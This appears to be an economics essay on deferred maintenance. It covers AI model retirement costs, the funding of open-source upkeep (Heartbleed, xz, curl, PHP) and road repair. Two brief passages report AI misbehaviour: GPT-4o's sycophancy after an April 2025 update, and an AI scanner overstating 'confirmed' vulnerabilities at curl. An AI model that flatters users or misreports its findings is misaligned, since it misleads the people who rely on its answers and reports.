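Suppose a model has 500 customers, and each needs 80 hours at $120 an hour to move to its replacement. Each customer spends $9,600, and together they spend $4.8 million. Keeping the old model in service for another three months would cost the developer $2 million. If that spared the customers all of the work, the net gain would be $2.8 million.

But a customer that still needs the product in three months will have to do the same 80 hours of work then. If the extension only postpones the work, the developer spends $2 million to delay its customers' $4.8 million expense by three months, which saves them about $113,000 at an interest rate of 10% a year.

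Ignoring interest, the extension pays for itself if it eliminates at least 42% of the work (2 ÷ 4.8 ≈ 0.42). It may do so for customers who are about to close their product anyway, or who can wait for a later model and skip a migration. The extra time is worth more if a rushed migration would let through a dangerous fault, because the 80 hours don't include the harm from such faults.

A developer could also keep every model available for three months longer. If models last 14 months, as Sonnet 4.5 did, customers migrate 17 times in 238 months. If models last 17 months, they migrate 14 times. Avoiding three migrations saves customers $14.4 million, but the 14 extensions cost the developer $28 million. For models that last only four months, the same extension reduces the number of migrations in 28 months from seven to four. That also saves customers $14.4 million, but the four extensions cost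 only $8 million. On these invented numbers, an extension saves customers more than it costs the developer only if models would otherwise last less than 7.2 months. The case for an extension is strongest for models like Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google replaced after 56 days. However, moving between two such similar models may take much less than 80 hours, which would weaken even that case.

Even an extension worth buying may be hard to find a buyer for. If all 500 customers shared the $2 million, each would pay $4,000 to avoid spending $9,600. But the machines cost about the same however many customers contribute, so if fewer than 209 join, each one's share is more than the migration would cost. Each customer would also rather let the others pay. Dedicated capacity from OpenAI is therefore more likely to suit a large bank than the triage vendor.

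The developer compares the $2 million with the business it expects to lose. A customer that has to test a new model anyway can test a competitor's for little extra, so retirement is a natural time to switch. In *Are Gemini discontinuation dates also applying to Vertex API calls?*, a customer about to launch a product on Gemini 2.0 Flash discovered that the model would be retired in two months and considered looking for another provider. The risk of losing customers is some reason for developers to give generous notice, though a weaker one when rivals retire models just as quickly.

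### GPT-4o in ChatGPT

People can lose more than hours of work when a model is retired. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had become attached to GPT-4o's manner, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI removed it again in February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has so many users that this could still be several hundred thousand people.

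Software developers had more time than ChatGPT subscribers, who could not choose to stay on a particular version of the model. VentureBeat reported that developers using the chat version of GPT-4o would have about three months to migrate, and OpenAI will keep its dated versions running until January 2027.

The protests are good evidence that OpenAI should have given notice the first time, but weaker evidence that it should have kept GPT-4o indefinitely. People can be attached to a model that is bad for them, and OpenAI's April 2025 update had made GPT-4o sycophantic.

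### Keeping the weights

Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term and hopes to make past models available again at some point. Storing a model costs far less than running it for users. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, keeping them costs $480 a year.

Anthropic lists risks to safety and model welfare among the downsides of retirement, and it has begun to interview models before retiring them. Anthropic reports that in a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave generally neutral answers about its own retirement and asked for a standard interview process and more help for users who value a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page for such users.

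After a model is retired, its stored weights don't help the hospital, because nurses can't use a model that isn't running. The weights could help a researcher, or someone investigating an old accident, if Anthropic agreed to run the model again. Even then, the answers might differ slightly from the originals unless Anthropic had also kept the filters and other software around the model.

### The case for prompt retirement

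Retiring a model promptly can be good upkeep, because a neglected model may be worse than none. Anthropic classes a model as "legacy" once it stops receiving updates, and it has warned that deprecated models are likely to be less reliable than active ones. Customers may assume that a model is still maintained because it still answers.

Suppose nurses working alone rate 8% of heart patients too low, and nurses using a well-maintained assistant rate 5% too low. If the assistant is neglected and that 5% rises to 20%, the hospital would do better to switch it off. But nobody may notice the problem until the developer announces the model's retirement and the vendor has to run old cases through a new one. That test could reveal the effects of the changed intake form and the forgotten "chest" line, which are unrelated to the model's age. Copies of an open-weight model have no such deadline, because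 the developer can't switch them off.

This is a good argument against running a model that nobody maintains, but it doesn't justify short notice. A model's weights don't change with age, and the developer decides how much monitoring and patching an old model gets. A developer that maintains a model until the day it is retired can give the hospital six months to move without exposing patients to a neglected system.

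## What does open-source software show about paying for shared upkeep?

The owner of a hosted model can charge customers for its upkeep and switch it off when they stop paying. Nobody can do this with open-source software, because its authors publish the code under a licence that lets anyone use, copy and change it for free. The triage vendor's product almost certainly contains some, because few programmers write their own code for routine jobs such as sending data over the internet. Programmers have worried for years about who will maintain this shared code, and several programmes now pay people to do it.

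### Why each user waits for the others

A repair to open-source code is what economists call a public good, because one company's use of it doesn't leave less for others, and nobody can stop those who don't pay from using it.

Suppose 1,000 companies use the same free library (a package of ready-made code), and its faults cost each of them $500 a year. An engineer could prevent those faults for $100,000 a year. Together the companies would save $500,000, but a company that hired the engineer on its own would spend $100,000 to save $500. If they agreed to pay $100 each, any one of them could free ride by dropping out, keeping its $100 and still getting nearly every repair.

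One large user can keep shared software from being neglected. If the same faults would cost a cloud company $150,000 a year, it gains by paying for the engineer itself, and the other 1,000 companies get the repairs free. But the cloud company will have its engineer fix the faults that affect cloud companies.

The researcher Nadia Eghbal described the result in *Roads and Bridges*, a 2016 report for the Ford Foundation. According to the foundation's summary, *Every day we rely on digital infrastructure built by volunteers*, many companies build products on this software, but few of the projects are well funded, and the volunteers who maintain them are typically underpaid and overstressed. Eghbal later argued that the scarce resource is the attention of the maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project and keep it working. Extra copies of the code take none of their time,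 but every question, fault report and offer of new code does. A project therefore gets more work as it becomes popular, without getting more money.

Many open-source projects have only one maintainer. BMann Consulting's *Open Source is one person* quotes a 2025 count in which about 7 million of 11.8 million projects had a single maintainer. Most of those projects probably matter to very few people. More worryingly, about half of the 13,000 most downloaded packages on NPM, where JavaScript programmers get shared code, also had a single maintainer. *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Ferreira, 2026) covers a later report, which found that nearly half of critical open-source software relies on one or two people.

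### What the software is worth

The economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated the value of this software in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024). Their supply-side estimate is $4.15 billion, the cost of writing the most widely used open-source software again, once. Their demand-side estimate is $8.8 trillion, which is what the companies that use it would have to spend if they had to buy or develop it themselves (figures quoted in Willison, 2025; definitions from the Open Logistics Foundation).

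The second figure is about 2,100 times the first, mainly because it counts the same code again for each company that uses it. This is a fair way to represent a public good, since one piece of work benefits thousands of users. But it overstates what users would pay. If a free library disappeared, someone would write a replacement and sell it to the other companies, so they wouldn't each have to write their own.

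Neither figure measures upkeep. A library that cost $1 million to write might need $20,000 of work a year or $500,000, and the estimates don't distinguish between the two. Another of the paper's results is more useful to funders. According to Heise's *Harvard study*, about 5% of the developers account for 96% of the demand-side value. A funder could therefore support much of that value by paying a fairly small number of people, if the people who wrote the code still maintain it.

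### Heartbleed

On 7 April 2014 the maintainers of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites, fixed a bug known as Heartbleed. The bug let outsiders read fragments of a server's memory, which could include passwords and secret keys. It had been in released versions since March 2012, when a new feature introduced it. A volunteer had written the feature, and the colleague who reviewed it missed the bug.

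OpenSSL then had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. It earned more from consulting, but the clients chose the work. Steve Marquess, who managed the project's finances, wrote afterwards that it needed at least six full-time people to maintain the code without chasing commercial contracts. In the following days, donors gave about $9,000, which at $120 an hour buys less than two weeks of an engineer's time. Far more came from about a dozen technology companies, which each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years through the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. Part of that money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

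A second paid reviewer might also have missed the mistake, and companies with thousands of engineers release faults just as bad. Still, $2,000 a year was plainly too little given the harm, and the companies that pledged millions in 2014 could have done so in 2012.

### The xz backdoor

xz is a small tool for compressing files that comes with many versions of the Linux operating system. One person maintained it as an unpaid hobby. From late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent in useful contributions, while other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed the maintainer to accept help. Jia Tan gradually gained the power to publish new versions and, in February and March 2024, published two that contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for an attacker.

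Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz and warned the public on 29 March. By then the two versions had mainly reached test editions of the major Linux systems.

More money might not have helped, because someone who wanted to support xz in 2023 could easily have ended up paying Jia Tan, who was doing much of the work. The project had no second person whom others had good reason to trust, and nobody had time to check a second person's work. Salaried maintainers would make this kind of deception harder, because an employer usually knows who its staff are. But part of the backdoor was only in the packaged release, not in the public code that reviewers normally read, so a careful reviewer could have missed it. Freund found it largely by luck, while testing the speed of a database.

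### Pay and quitting

Most open-source maintainers are still unpaid. *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* reports on a mid-2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers by Tidelift, a company that channels money to them from businesses. *Survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior* splits that 60% into the 44% of respondents who would like to be paid and the 16% who wouldn't. Of all respondents, 24% maintained software as an explicit part of a salaried job, and 25% got some income from donations.

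Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* describes an earlier survey in which 22% of maintainers had quit a project and another 36% had considered it. Their most common reasons were competing priorities in life and work (54%), loss of interest (51%) and burnout (44%). Only 38% said the pay was too low to make the work worthwhile, up from 32%. Pay could help maintainers whose day jobs compete with the project, but it would do little for those who have lost interest.

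In the 2024 survey, 53% of paid maintainers had several people review each change, compared with 27% of unpaid maintainers. The survey also found that 50% of paid maintainers had a defined process for managing the other software their project relies on, compared with 33% of unpaid maintainers. Tidelift's *Paid maintainers do more maintenance and documentation work than unpaid maintainers* reports a similar difference for upkeep in general.

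These figures are direct evidence on whether paying maintainers improves maintenance, but they aren't conclusive. Companies tend to pay people who work on large, well-run projects, and such projects have several reviewers whether or not anyone is paid. A maintainer working alone can't arrange a review by several people, however high the salary. Tidelift also has a commercial interest in the result.

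### Machine-written reports at curl

The best record of how AI has affected this work comes from curl, a tool and library for transferring data. The project estimates that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has worked on it full-time since 2019, and companies that buy support contracts pay for some of the team.

curl used to run a bug bounty, a reward for outsiders who report security flaws. During 2025, people sent it more and more reports that language models had written and nobody had checked. Suppose such a report takes five minutes to produce and has a 1% chance of earning $1,000. The sender can expect $10 for five minutes' work. If the maintainers need two hours to check each one, they spend 200 hours for every real flaw.

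According to LWN, Stenberg added a form that asked whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts, and shaming them in public worked only partly. The project then ended the bounty at the start of February 2026.

Poor reports soon stopped being the main problem. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April, 15–16% of reports identified a real vulnerability, about the same as before AI, and many of the others pointed to ordinary bugs. Ending the reward may have helped, but AI models were also getting much better at finding flaws. Meanwhile, reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend. Poor reports are still a problem for some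 projects. A Linux Foundation survey covered by Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, found that low-quality AI submissions hit large projects hardest and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern.

In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) described reports arriving more than once a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. If a report takes four hours on average to check, repair and document, the work has grown from about six hours a week to 28. Even a good tool leaves much of this work to people. When Anthropic's Mythos model scanned curl in the spring, its report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the security team took several hours to establish that only one was real.

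All this has made curl safer. In less than a year, other AI tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes. But attackers can use the same tools, so a known or easily found flaw is more dangerous than it was in 2024. The amount worth spending on repairs has therefore risen along with the workload.

Funding has not kept up, so the maintainers have cut back. They accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. In October they released 22 security repairs at once, by Stenberg's (2026) count, including one for curl's first flaw rated "high" since 2023, which an Anthropic employee had found with the company's scanner. From 26 October they began to handle all but the most serious flaws in public. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will share the work. He accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit each flaw before users get the repair, which means that the maintainers' overload also puts users at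 greater risk.

The July pause was also a small test of free riding. curl kept supporting its paying customers that month, which gave other companies a reason to start paying, but none did. Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried. They may also have expected to get the repairs free in August, as they did, and a large company can easily take more than a month to approve a contract. Apple has shipped curl with its computers for 25 years under a licence that doesn't require payment and, according to Stenberg, has never sponsored the project.

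### A flaw in PHP that waited two years

A third failure, in October 2026, shows that funding can help people find a problem that nobody then has time to fix. PHP is a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites. On 21 October, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server. Krebs (2026), in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, reported that every version from the past decade had at least one of the flaws and that some government websites went offline.

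*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they didn't seem exploitable. In 2026 a security team called Calif, with help from AI, showed that they were. The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, acknowledged that it had known of one flaw in 2024 and called the delay a structural failure (Constantin, *A structural failure*, 2026). It blamed a shortage of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus (EconoTimes, *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak*, 2026).

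The PHP Foundation's director told Reuters that she was its only full-time employee (*PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says*, 2026). *PHP Foundation* (2026), from the Russian computing publisher Otkrytye Sistemy, adds that 14 part-time contractors and an unpaid board do the rest of the work. A bigger budget would have paid for more specialists, but it wouldn't have changed how the foundation made decisions. The foundation is now trying to change both.

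The emergency response itself went fairly well. Whittaker judges that the maintainers and their helpers largely averted a wave of mass hacking.

### What the funding programmes have bought

GitHub Sponsors lets people and companies donate regularly to developers through the website where most of them publish their code. A quarter of the maintainers in the 2024 survey received donations, but that figure doesn't measure how much they received. Donors, like managers, notice new features more easily than prevented faults, and they give most readily after a disaster. Stenberg admits he envies projects that once released a horrible bug, because some of them then got the money to hire several engineers.

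Grants can pay for maintenance that donors overlook, such as security audits. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which spends public money on open-source software, commissioned a two-month security audit of PHP in 2024. Heise's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities* reports that the audit found 27 vulnerabilities. But the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) says that a limited budget confined the audit to the most critical parts of the code. The flaws behind the October 2026 emergency remained in the code afterwards. A maintainer who stays can deal with problems that appear after an audit ends.

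Alpha-Omega, a programme linked to the Linux Foundation, has the clearest published totals. In 2025 it spent $5.8 million on 14 critical projects, completed more than 60 audits and fixed 52 vulnerabilities, according to SoftwareSeni's *Why the open source maintainer crisis became a boardroom emergency*. That is about $414,000 per project, or $112,000 per vulnerability fixed. The second figure isn't a fair price for a repair, because the money also paid for audits and other work that may prevent future flaws. A programme could also raise its count of repairs by choosing badly written software, which has more flaws to fix.

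In March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and others provided another $12.5 million. The PHP Foundation (2026) used some of it, received through an Alpha-Omega grant, to set up a security team. The foundation says ordinary contributions go mainly to developers working on the language itself, whose work includes both repairs and new features.

Companies can also give staff time. The 24% of maintainers whose salaried jobs include the work have steadier support than a grant or donation provides. Employees can take on tasks that would otherwise overwhelm a small project. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. That spared the maintainers from sorting the raw findings themselves. At four hours each,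 the remaining reports would still take about 66 hours per project.

Support contracts seem to pay for maintenance fairly well. Customers buy help and reliable releases, so the maintainer doesn't have to add features to get paid. One curl release in 2026 contained 302 bug fixes and six other changes after 70 days of work. But curl may always have favoured repairs, and that may be why its customers like it.

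None of these results shows what would have happened without the money. A funder with more good applicants than it can afford could choose among them by lottery, then compare how quickly the funded and unfunded projects repair serious flaws. It should also count who is still maintaining each project after three years. Until someone does this, the case for the programmes rests mainly on the real flaws they found and on how little they cost compared with an emergency that affects most of the web.

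### Open-weight models

Suppose the triage vendor stops renting its model and runs an open-weight one, which 200 other small medical firms also use. The model underrates pain when patients describe it in a second language. One firm could fine-tune the model to fix this, test the result properly and share it for $60,000. Alternatively, each firm could add a few lines to its own prompt and test them for $1,500. No firm will spend $60,000 when $1,500 solves its own problem, so the 201 firms together spend about $300,000 on 201 slightly different workarounds.

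Free riding tends to leave faults in ordinary code unrepaired, whereas many users of an AI model repair the same fault separately without repairing the model itself. Firms that can't afford a repair or don't know about the fault do nothing, as does whoever downloads the model next.

Open-source programmers avoid much of this duplication by sending repairs back to the project. A maintainer can often check a ten-line change in an hour by reading it, but can't check a change to a model's weights that way. Two fine-tuned versions of a model, one better with patients who describe pain in a second language and the other better with feverish children, also don't combine as reliably as two repairs to different parts of a program.

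More thorough repairs require retraining, which for a large model takes thousands of chips and usually data the developer hasn't published. So only the developer can realistically maintain the weights, and it earns nothing directly from a hospital that downloads them. It may still publish better versions to attract customers to its other products, but a new version helps only the users who adopt it.

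curl has the same difficulty with old copies. An American power company found an outdated copy of the library on its computers and asked the project to update it. Stenberg had to refuse, because some other company's product had installed that copy and only its maker could safely replace it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers responsible for such updates. With models the chain can be longer. If the developer corrects the weights, everyone who has fine-tuned the old version has to repeat the fine-tuning and the tests, and so does anyone who built on their versions.

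Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, keeps a history of changes to each model, so outsiders can see when the uploader last changed it. That date is a poor guide to upkeep, because a recent change may only correct a spelling mistake in the description, and a developer may leave an old model alone after publishing the repair as a separate model. It would be more useful to count changes to the weights, warnings about known faults, and replies to users who report problems.

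| | Open-source code | Open-weight model | Hosted closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can find a fault's cause | Anyone able to read the code | Users can show the fault, but seldom its cause in the weights | Mainly the developer |
| Who can repair it | Anyone, if a maintainer accepts the change | The developer, or each user in its own copy | The developer |
| How users get the repair | They install it | They install it and repeat any fine-tuning | The developer installs it for everyone |
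| Who pays | Volunteers, employers, donors and grant-makers | The developer if it chooses, and each user for workarounds | Customers, through the price |

The lessons from open source apply best to the code and test cases used with a model's weights. The programs that run open-weight models are often open source themselves, and they have the usual shortage of reviewers. A shared set of test cases is also a public good, and outsiders can build one even though they cannot retrain the model. If each of the 201 firms contributed 20 old triage notes with known outcomes and the patients' names removed, they would have about 4,000 cases for testing every new version. A grant like the one that paid for the PHP audit could fund checking and updating the cases.

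The owner of a closed model charges every customer, so customers can't free ride on each other the way users of open-source software can. If the developer still does too little upkeep, free riding among users isn't the reason.

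## What do roads and bridges show about deferred maintenance?

Free riding can't explain neglected roads either, because governments own most roads and can tax the people who use them. Yet economists and engineers have complained for decades that governments build roads and bridges and then let them decay. They have measured things that nobody has measured for AI, such as the return on maintenance spending and whether the public punishes neglect.

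### What a dollar of maintenance earns

Rioja surveyed this research for a 2012 conference in *What Is the Value of Infrastructure Maintenance?* Most of the figures he collected are economic rates of return. A project's rate of return is the interest rate at which its benefits to society would just cover its costs, so a project that returns well above the government's borrowing rate is a good investment. In 1988 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated returns of 25% to 38% for American highway maintenance. Returns on World Bank road projects ranged from 23% in Gambia to 100% for routine maintenance in Burkina Faso. In 1994 the World Bank put the return on road maintenance at almost twice the return on projects that mainly built new roads.

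The American estimate also shows that returns fall as maintenance increases. Keeping maintenance at its existing level earned the highest return, and raising it enough to meet minimum standards earned about 29%. Repairing every deficiency would have cost more than it saved in transport costs.

The World Bank's figures come from its own reports on projects it chose to finance, and those projects may not be typical. The 42% return in Jamaica covers only the part of the project that was complete, which was about 70%.

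Much of the benefit of road maintenance goes to drivers. In 1992 a Zambian hauliers' federation ran one set of vehicles on a good road and another on a potholed road for a year. Repairs to the second set cost about $14,000 more, and none of that expense appeared in the road agency's budget.

### The best split between building and repair

High returns on some projects don't prove that a whole country spends too little. In Rioja's model, next year's stock of infrastructure is D + (1 − δ)K, where K is this year's stock, D is new construction and δ is the fraction that wears out. Maintenance lowers δ and heavier use raises it. Foreign donors pay for D, while the government must raise taxes to pay for maintenance. The more the donors build relative to what already exists, the less the government should spend on upkeep. Brazil built 6,000 km of paved roads between 1979 and 1984 while 8,000 km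 of its existing roads fell into poor condition. If outsiders pay for the new roads, a government can gain from building while existing roads decay, even when repairs would have been a better use of everyone's money.

In a model by Kalaitzidakis and Kalyvitis, whose work Rioja reviews, the government pays for both maintenance and new building. Economic growth rises with the ratio of maintenance to new building up to some best ratio and then falls. They tested this on Canada from 1956 to 1993 and found that it had spent too much on maintenance, which took 21% of public infrastructure spending when the best share was about 14%. A later study of the United States by Kalyvitis and Vella found that total spending had been close to the best level, but that state and local governments should have spent more on operations and maintenance. They may have spent too little because the federal government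 offered them matching grants for new construction.

These results depend on poor data. Much maintenance involves no market transaction, and countries record it in different accounts or not at all. Canada's survey is one of the few systematic records. Another economist, Brox, judged in 2008 that Canada had since neglected maintenance and needed about $123 billion worth.

American road conditions have improved by some measures and worsened by others. Glaeser and Poterba (2021), in *Economic Perspectives on Infrastructure Investment*, report that the share of urban interstate miles in the smoothest category rose from 3.5% in 1993 to 40% in 2019. Across all urban roads, however, the share in the roughest category rose from 18.5% to 33%. The share of bridges classed as structurally deficient fell from 16.5% in 1998 to 8.9% in 2017. According to the Federal Highway Administration, governments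 spent less from 1994 to 2013 than its 1995 report had said was necessary, and congestion got worse, but pavements and bridges improved. Official estimates of need can therefore be too high.

Spending totals alone don't show whether states spend too much or too little on expanding roads, because that depends on the returns to expansion and to repair. Streetsblog (2019), for example, complained that American states spent an average of $21.3 billion on expanding roads between 2009 and 2014, almost as much as the $21.4 billion they spent on repair.

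### What delay adds to the bill

The case for prompt repair is strongest when damage causes further damage. For example, water gets into a small crack and weakens the layers beneath, so a road that needed a thin seal eventually needs rebuilding. Chang, Rodriguez and colleagues simulated 20 years of such deterioration in *Consequences of Delayed Maintenance of Pavement Networks*, using three road networks that started in different conditions. The table gives their results in millions of dollars. "Backlog" is the cost of work still outstanding at the end.

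| Condition at the start | All work done on time | Maintenance two years late | Nothing done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 231 | 159 spent + 133 backlog = 292 | 479 backlog |
| Fair | 325 | 192 spent + 210 backlog = 402 | 594 backlog |
| Poor | 457 | 248 spent + 263 backlog = 511 | 647 backlog |

A two-year delay raises the total bill by 26% for the good network and 12% for the poor one. The increase is smaller for the poor network because a road that already needs rebuilding can't get much more expensive to repair. The delay also appears to save money for a long time. The agency with the good network spends $72 million less over the 20 years, but it leaves the $133 million backlog to whoever is in charge afterwards. These results come from a simulation, so they are only as reliable as its assumptions about how fast roads decay.

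Advocates of maintenance often quote much larger savings. TSP2's *$1 in Pavement Preservation Saves $6 to $10 in Future Expenditures* cites a 1997 study by Michigan's transport department. By TSP2's account, the study found preventive maintenance more than six times as cost-effective as rehabilitation and reconstruction. That is a different claim from the one in the title, and it doesn't explain the $10. The trade magazine Better Roads repeats the $6 to $10 figure with the words "experience shows". ForConstructionPros' *Pay Me Now...Or Pay Me (More) Later* says rehabilitating a road can cost "six to 10 times" more than preserving it.

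Treating a road's surface costs much less than rebuilding it, but the treatment has to be repeated, so the saving is smaller than the ratio of the two prices. Chang and colleagues assume $4 per square yard for a thin surface treatment and $81 for rebuilding a main road, about 20 times as much. Suppose an untreated road needs rebuilding every 20 years, but a road that gets the $4 treatment every five years between rebuildings lasts 40. Over 40 years, seven treatments cost $28 and avoid one $81 reconstruction. Ignoring interest, each dollar of treatment saves $2.90, which is far less than $20 but still an excellent return. It is also close to a World Bank estimate for Latin America of $3 to $4 in early reconstruction for each dollar of maintenance withheld.

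*Strategic Scheduling of Infrastructure Repair and Maintenance*, a study for Indiana's transport department, warns that treating a road too early may also waste money, even though drivers enjoy the smoother surface.

### Building for votes

If maintenance often pays so well, politicians must have some reason to neglect it. In *The Political Economy of Transportation Investment*, Glaeser and Ponzetto (2017) model politicians who make projects too large when the costs are hidden from voters and too small when voters can easily see them. Each party chooses the project size, i, that maximises the sum of n × k × U(i) over all places, where n is a place's population, k is the share of residents who know about the project and U(i) is how well off the project leaves each resident. The parties choose the best size for the country if k is the same everywhere, so the distortion comes from differences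 in k between places.

Suppose a highway would bring local drivers $60 million in benefits and cost taxpayers elsewhere $100 million. If 80% of the drivers know about it but only 10% of the taxpayers do, a politician counts $48 million of benefits against $10 million of costs and builds the highway. Suppose another road would bring drivers $50 million in benefits and cost its neighbours $20 million in noise and disruption. If 20% of the drivers and 90% of the neighbours know about it, the politician counts $10 million of benefits against $18 million of costs and drops a worthwhile project.

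Glaeser and Ponzetto apply this argument to new building and don't model maintenance. Repairs also disturb the neighbours, and one of the paper's examples is the reconstruction of the Anderson Memorial Bridge between Cambridge and Boston. The bridge took one year to build in 1915 and more than eight to rebuild a century later, including four years of planning and public discussion. But their model doesn't establish that politicians neglect upkeep because its benefits go to people who don't notice them.

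Many economists think politicians favour new projects over maintenance. Glaeser and Poterba write of a political bias towards ribbon-cuttings, and Brookings' *The case for spending more on infrastructure maintenance* quotes Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary: "Nobody ever named a maintenance project". The best evidence that politicians expect new roads to win votes comes from India. Basistha, Dhillon and Roy Chaudhuri (2024), in *Elections and Rural Road Construction*, examined 150,000 rural roads and found that building increased before state elections, without lowering quality, raising costs or causing delays. The study doesn't show whether anyone maintained the roads afterwards.

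### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters reward prevention. They combined votes in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in the country's 3,141 counties, leaving out Alaska. They compared each county with itself across elections and controlled for national swings.

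Disaster relief won votes for the president's party. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per resident gained the party about 0.77 percentage points there, and each extra vote cost about $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on votes, even when a project started and finished within one presidential term. Voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, not money for collective purposes such as clearing debris. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

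Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle, and $15 in total. The $7 figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from about $1.60 to $13. It is also an average over past projects, and the next dollar would probably prevent less damage because governments tend to start with the most urgent work.

They study disasters, but drivers feel a pothole every day, while a weak levee looks fine until the flood. *San Diego's streets are bad and have been bad for a while* (Dillon, 2015) reports a study by the political scientists Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan, who found that each pothole complaint in the six months before a San Diego election cut the incumbent's vote in that precinct by 0.2 percentage points. All three incumbents still won easily. People who already disliked the incumbent may also have complained more,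 which would make the effect of potholes on the vote look larger than it was.

Politicians may also underestimate public support for preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which found that voters wanted more money for both preparedness and relief, while legislators were more willing to spend on relief. This is consistent with the election results, because people can favour preparedness without changing their vote over it.

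Interest in prevention also fades. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern, though part of the drop comes from a change in the survey question.

Together these studies show that voters reward visible help and mildly punish visible neglect. The disaster results make it reasonable to infer that voters ignore upkeep they can't see, but none of the studies tested this on roads.

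### Remedies that governments have tried

In the 1960s and 1970s, many developing countries set aside fuel taxes for road agencies in dedicated funds. These funds worked badly. Few outsiders checked how the agencies spent the money, and cabinet ministers could borrow it to pay government salaries. From the 1990s, countries set up a second kind of fund, which collects charges from road users and usually has a board with members from private business. Rioja reports that most countries with data had more money for maintenance afterwards, and that the share of roads in good condition typically grew by about 4% a year. Maintenance costs per kilometre fell by about 15% as private contractors took over more of the work. But World Bank staff judged that the funds covered only 40% to 50% of maintenance needs, and that main roads got the money at the expense of minor ones.

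Peru improved the upkeep of its minor roads by giving local people control. From 1995, communities chose which roads to repair, and provincial institutes hired more than 500 tiny local firms to maintain them. By 2005, about 13,000 km were getting adequate maintenance, and the cost of routine maintenance had fallen from $1,200 to $750 per kilometre. Households near the repaired roads earned more than similar households elsewhere, but the programme repaired the roads before maintaining them, so the difference can't be attributed to upkeep alone.

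**Published condition ratings.** Summers has proposed ranking every state and major city by how much maintenance it neglects each year, which might shame those at the bottom. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a rating that also counts other things might hardly change even if a mayor repaired every bridge in the city. The American Society of Civil Engineers, for example, grades the country's infrastructure partly on funding plans and innovation. Its grade for bridges rose only from C- to C+ while the share of structurally deficient bridges roughly halved. Its grade for roads fell from C+ in 1988 to D in 2021, although interstates had become much smoother.

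**Accounting rules.** Since a reform in 1999, American accounting standards have required state and local governments to include roads and bridges in their accounts. A government must either write off part of their value each year or inspect them regularly and keep them in a condition it chooses. Federal agencies also have to publish estimates of their deferred maintenance, though not as a debt on the balance sheet. The National Park Service's estimate rose from about $12 billion in 2018 to about $23 billion in 2023, partly because it changed its method. In 2020, Congress granted it up to $1.3 billion a year for five years, so publishing the backlog may have helped to win money, though it did not stop the backlog from growing.

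In 2011, the economist Matthew Kahn and the engineer David Levinson proposed a "fix it first" rule under which all federal fuel tax would go to existing roads and bridges, and a separate bank would fund new ones. The United States adopted a much weaker rule in 2012. A state must now reserve some federal money for repairs if too many of its interstates or major bridges are in poor condition. The share of all bridges classed as structurally deficient had already fallen to about 11% by then, and it kept falling at about the same pace, so the law had little obvious effect.

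A stricter rule could waste money. Glaeser and Poterba point out that some unsafe bridges carry so little traffic that it makes more sense to demolish them than rebuild them. The Federal Highway Administration finds that it pays to reduce driving on the worst pavement, but not necessarily to make the average road smoother. The CBO also warns that tying federal money to road condition could direct spending to places where repairs cost more than they are worth.

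Under an ordinary contract, a government pays for each pothole filled. Under a performance-based contract, it pays a firm a regular fee to keep a road within set limits for defects such as roughness and cracks. The firm gains from a $4 treatment that prevents an $81 reconstruction if the reconstruction would otherwise come before the contract ends. In the contract's last years, the firm has reason to let the road decline unless the government also sets a standard for the road's condition at handover. World Bank staff reported in 2005 that countries using such contracts had saved roughly 10% to 40%. Several of these countries also moved work from government crews to competing private firms, which may account for much of the saving.

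### Which lessons carry over to AI

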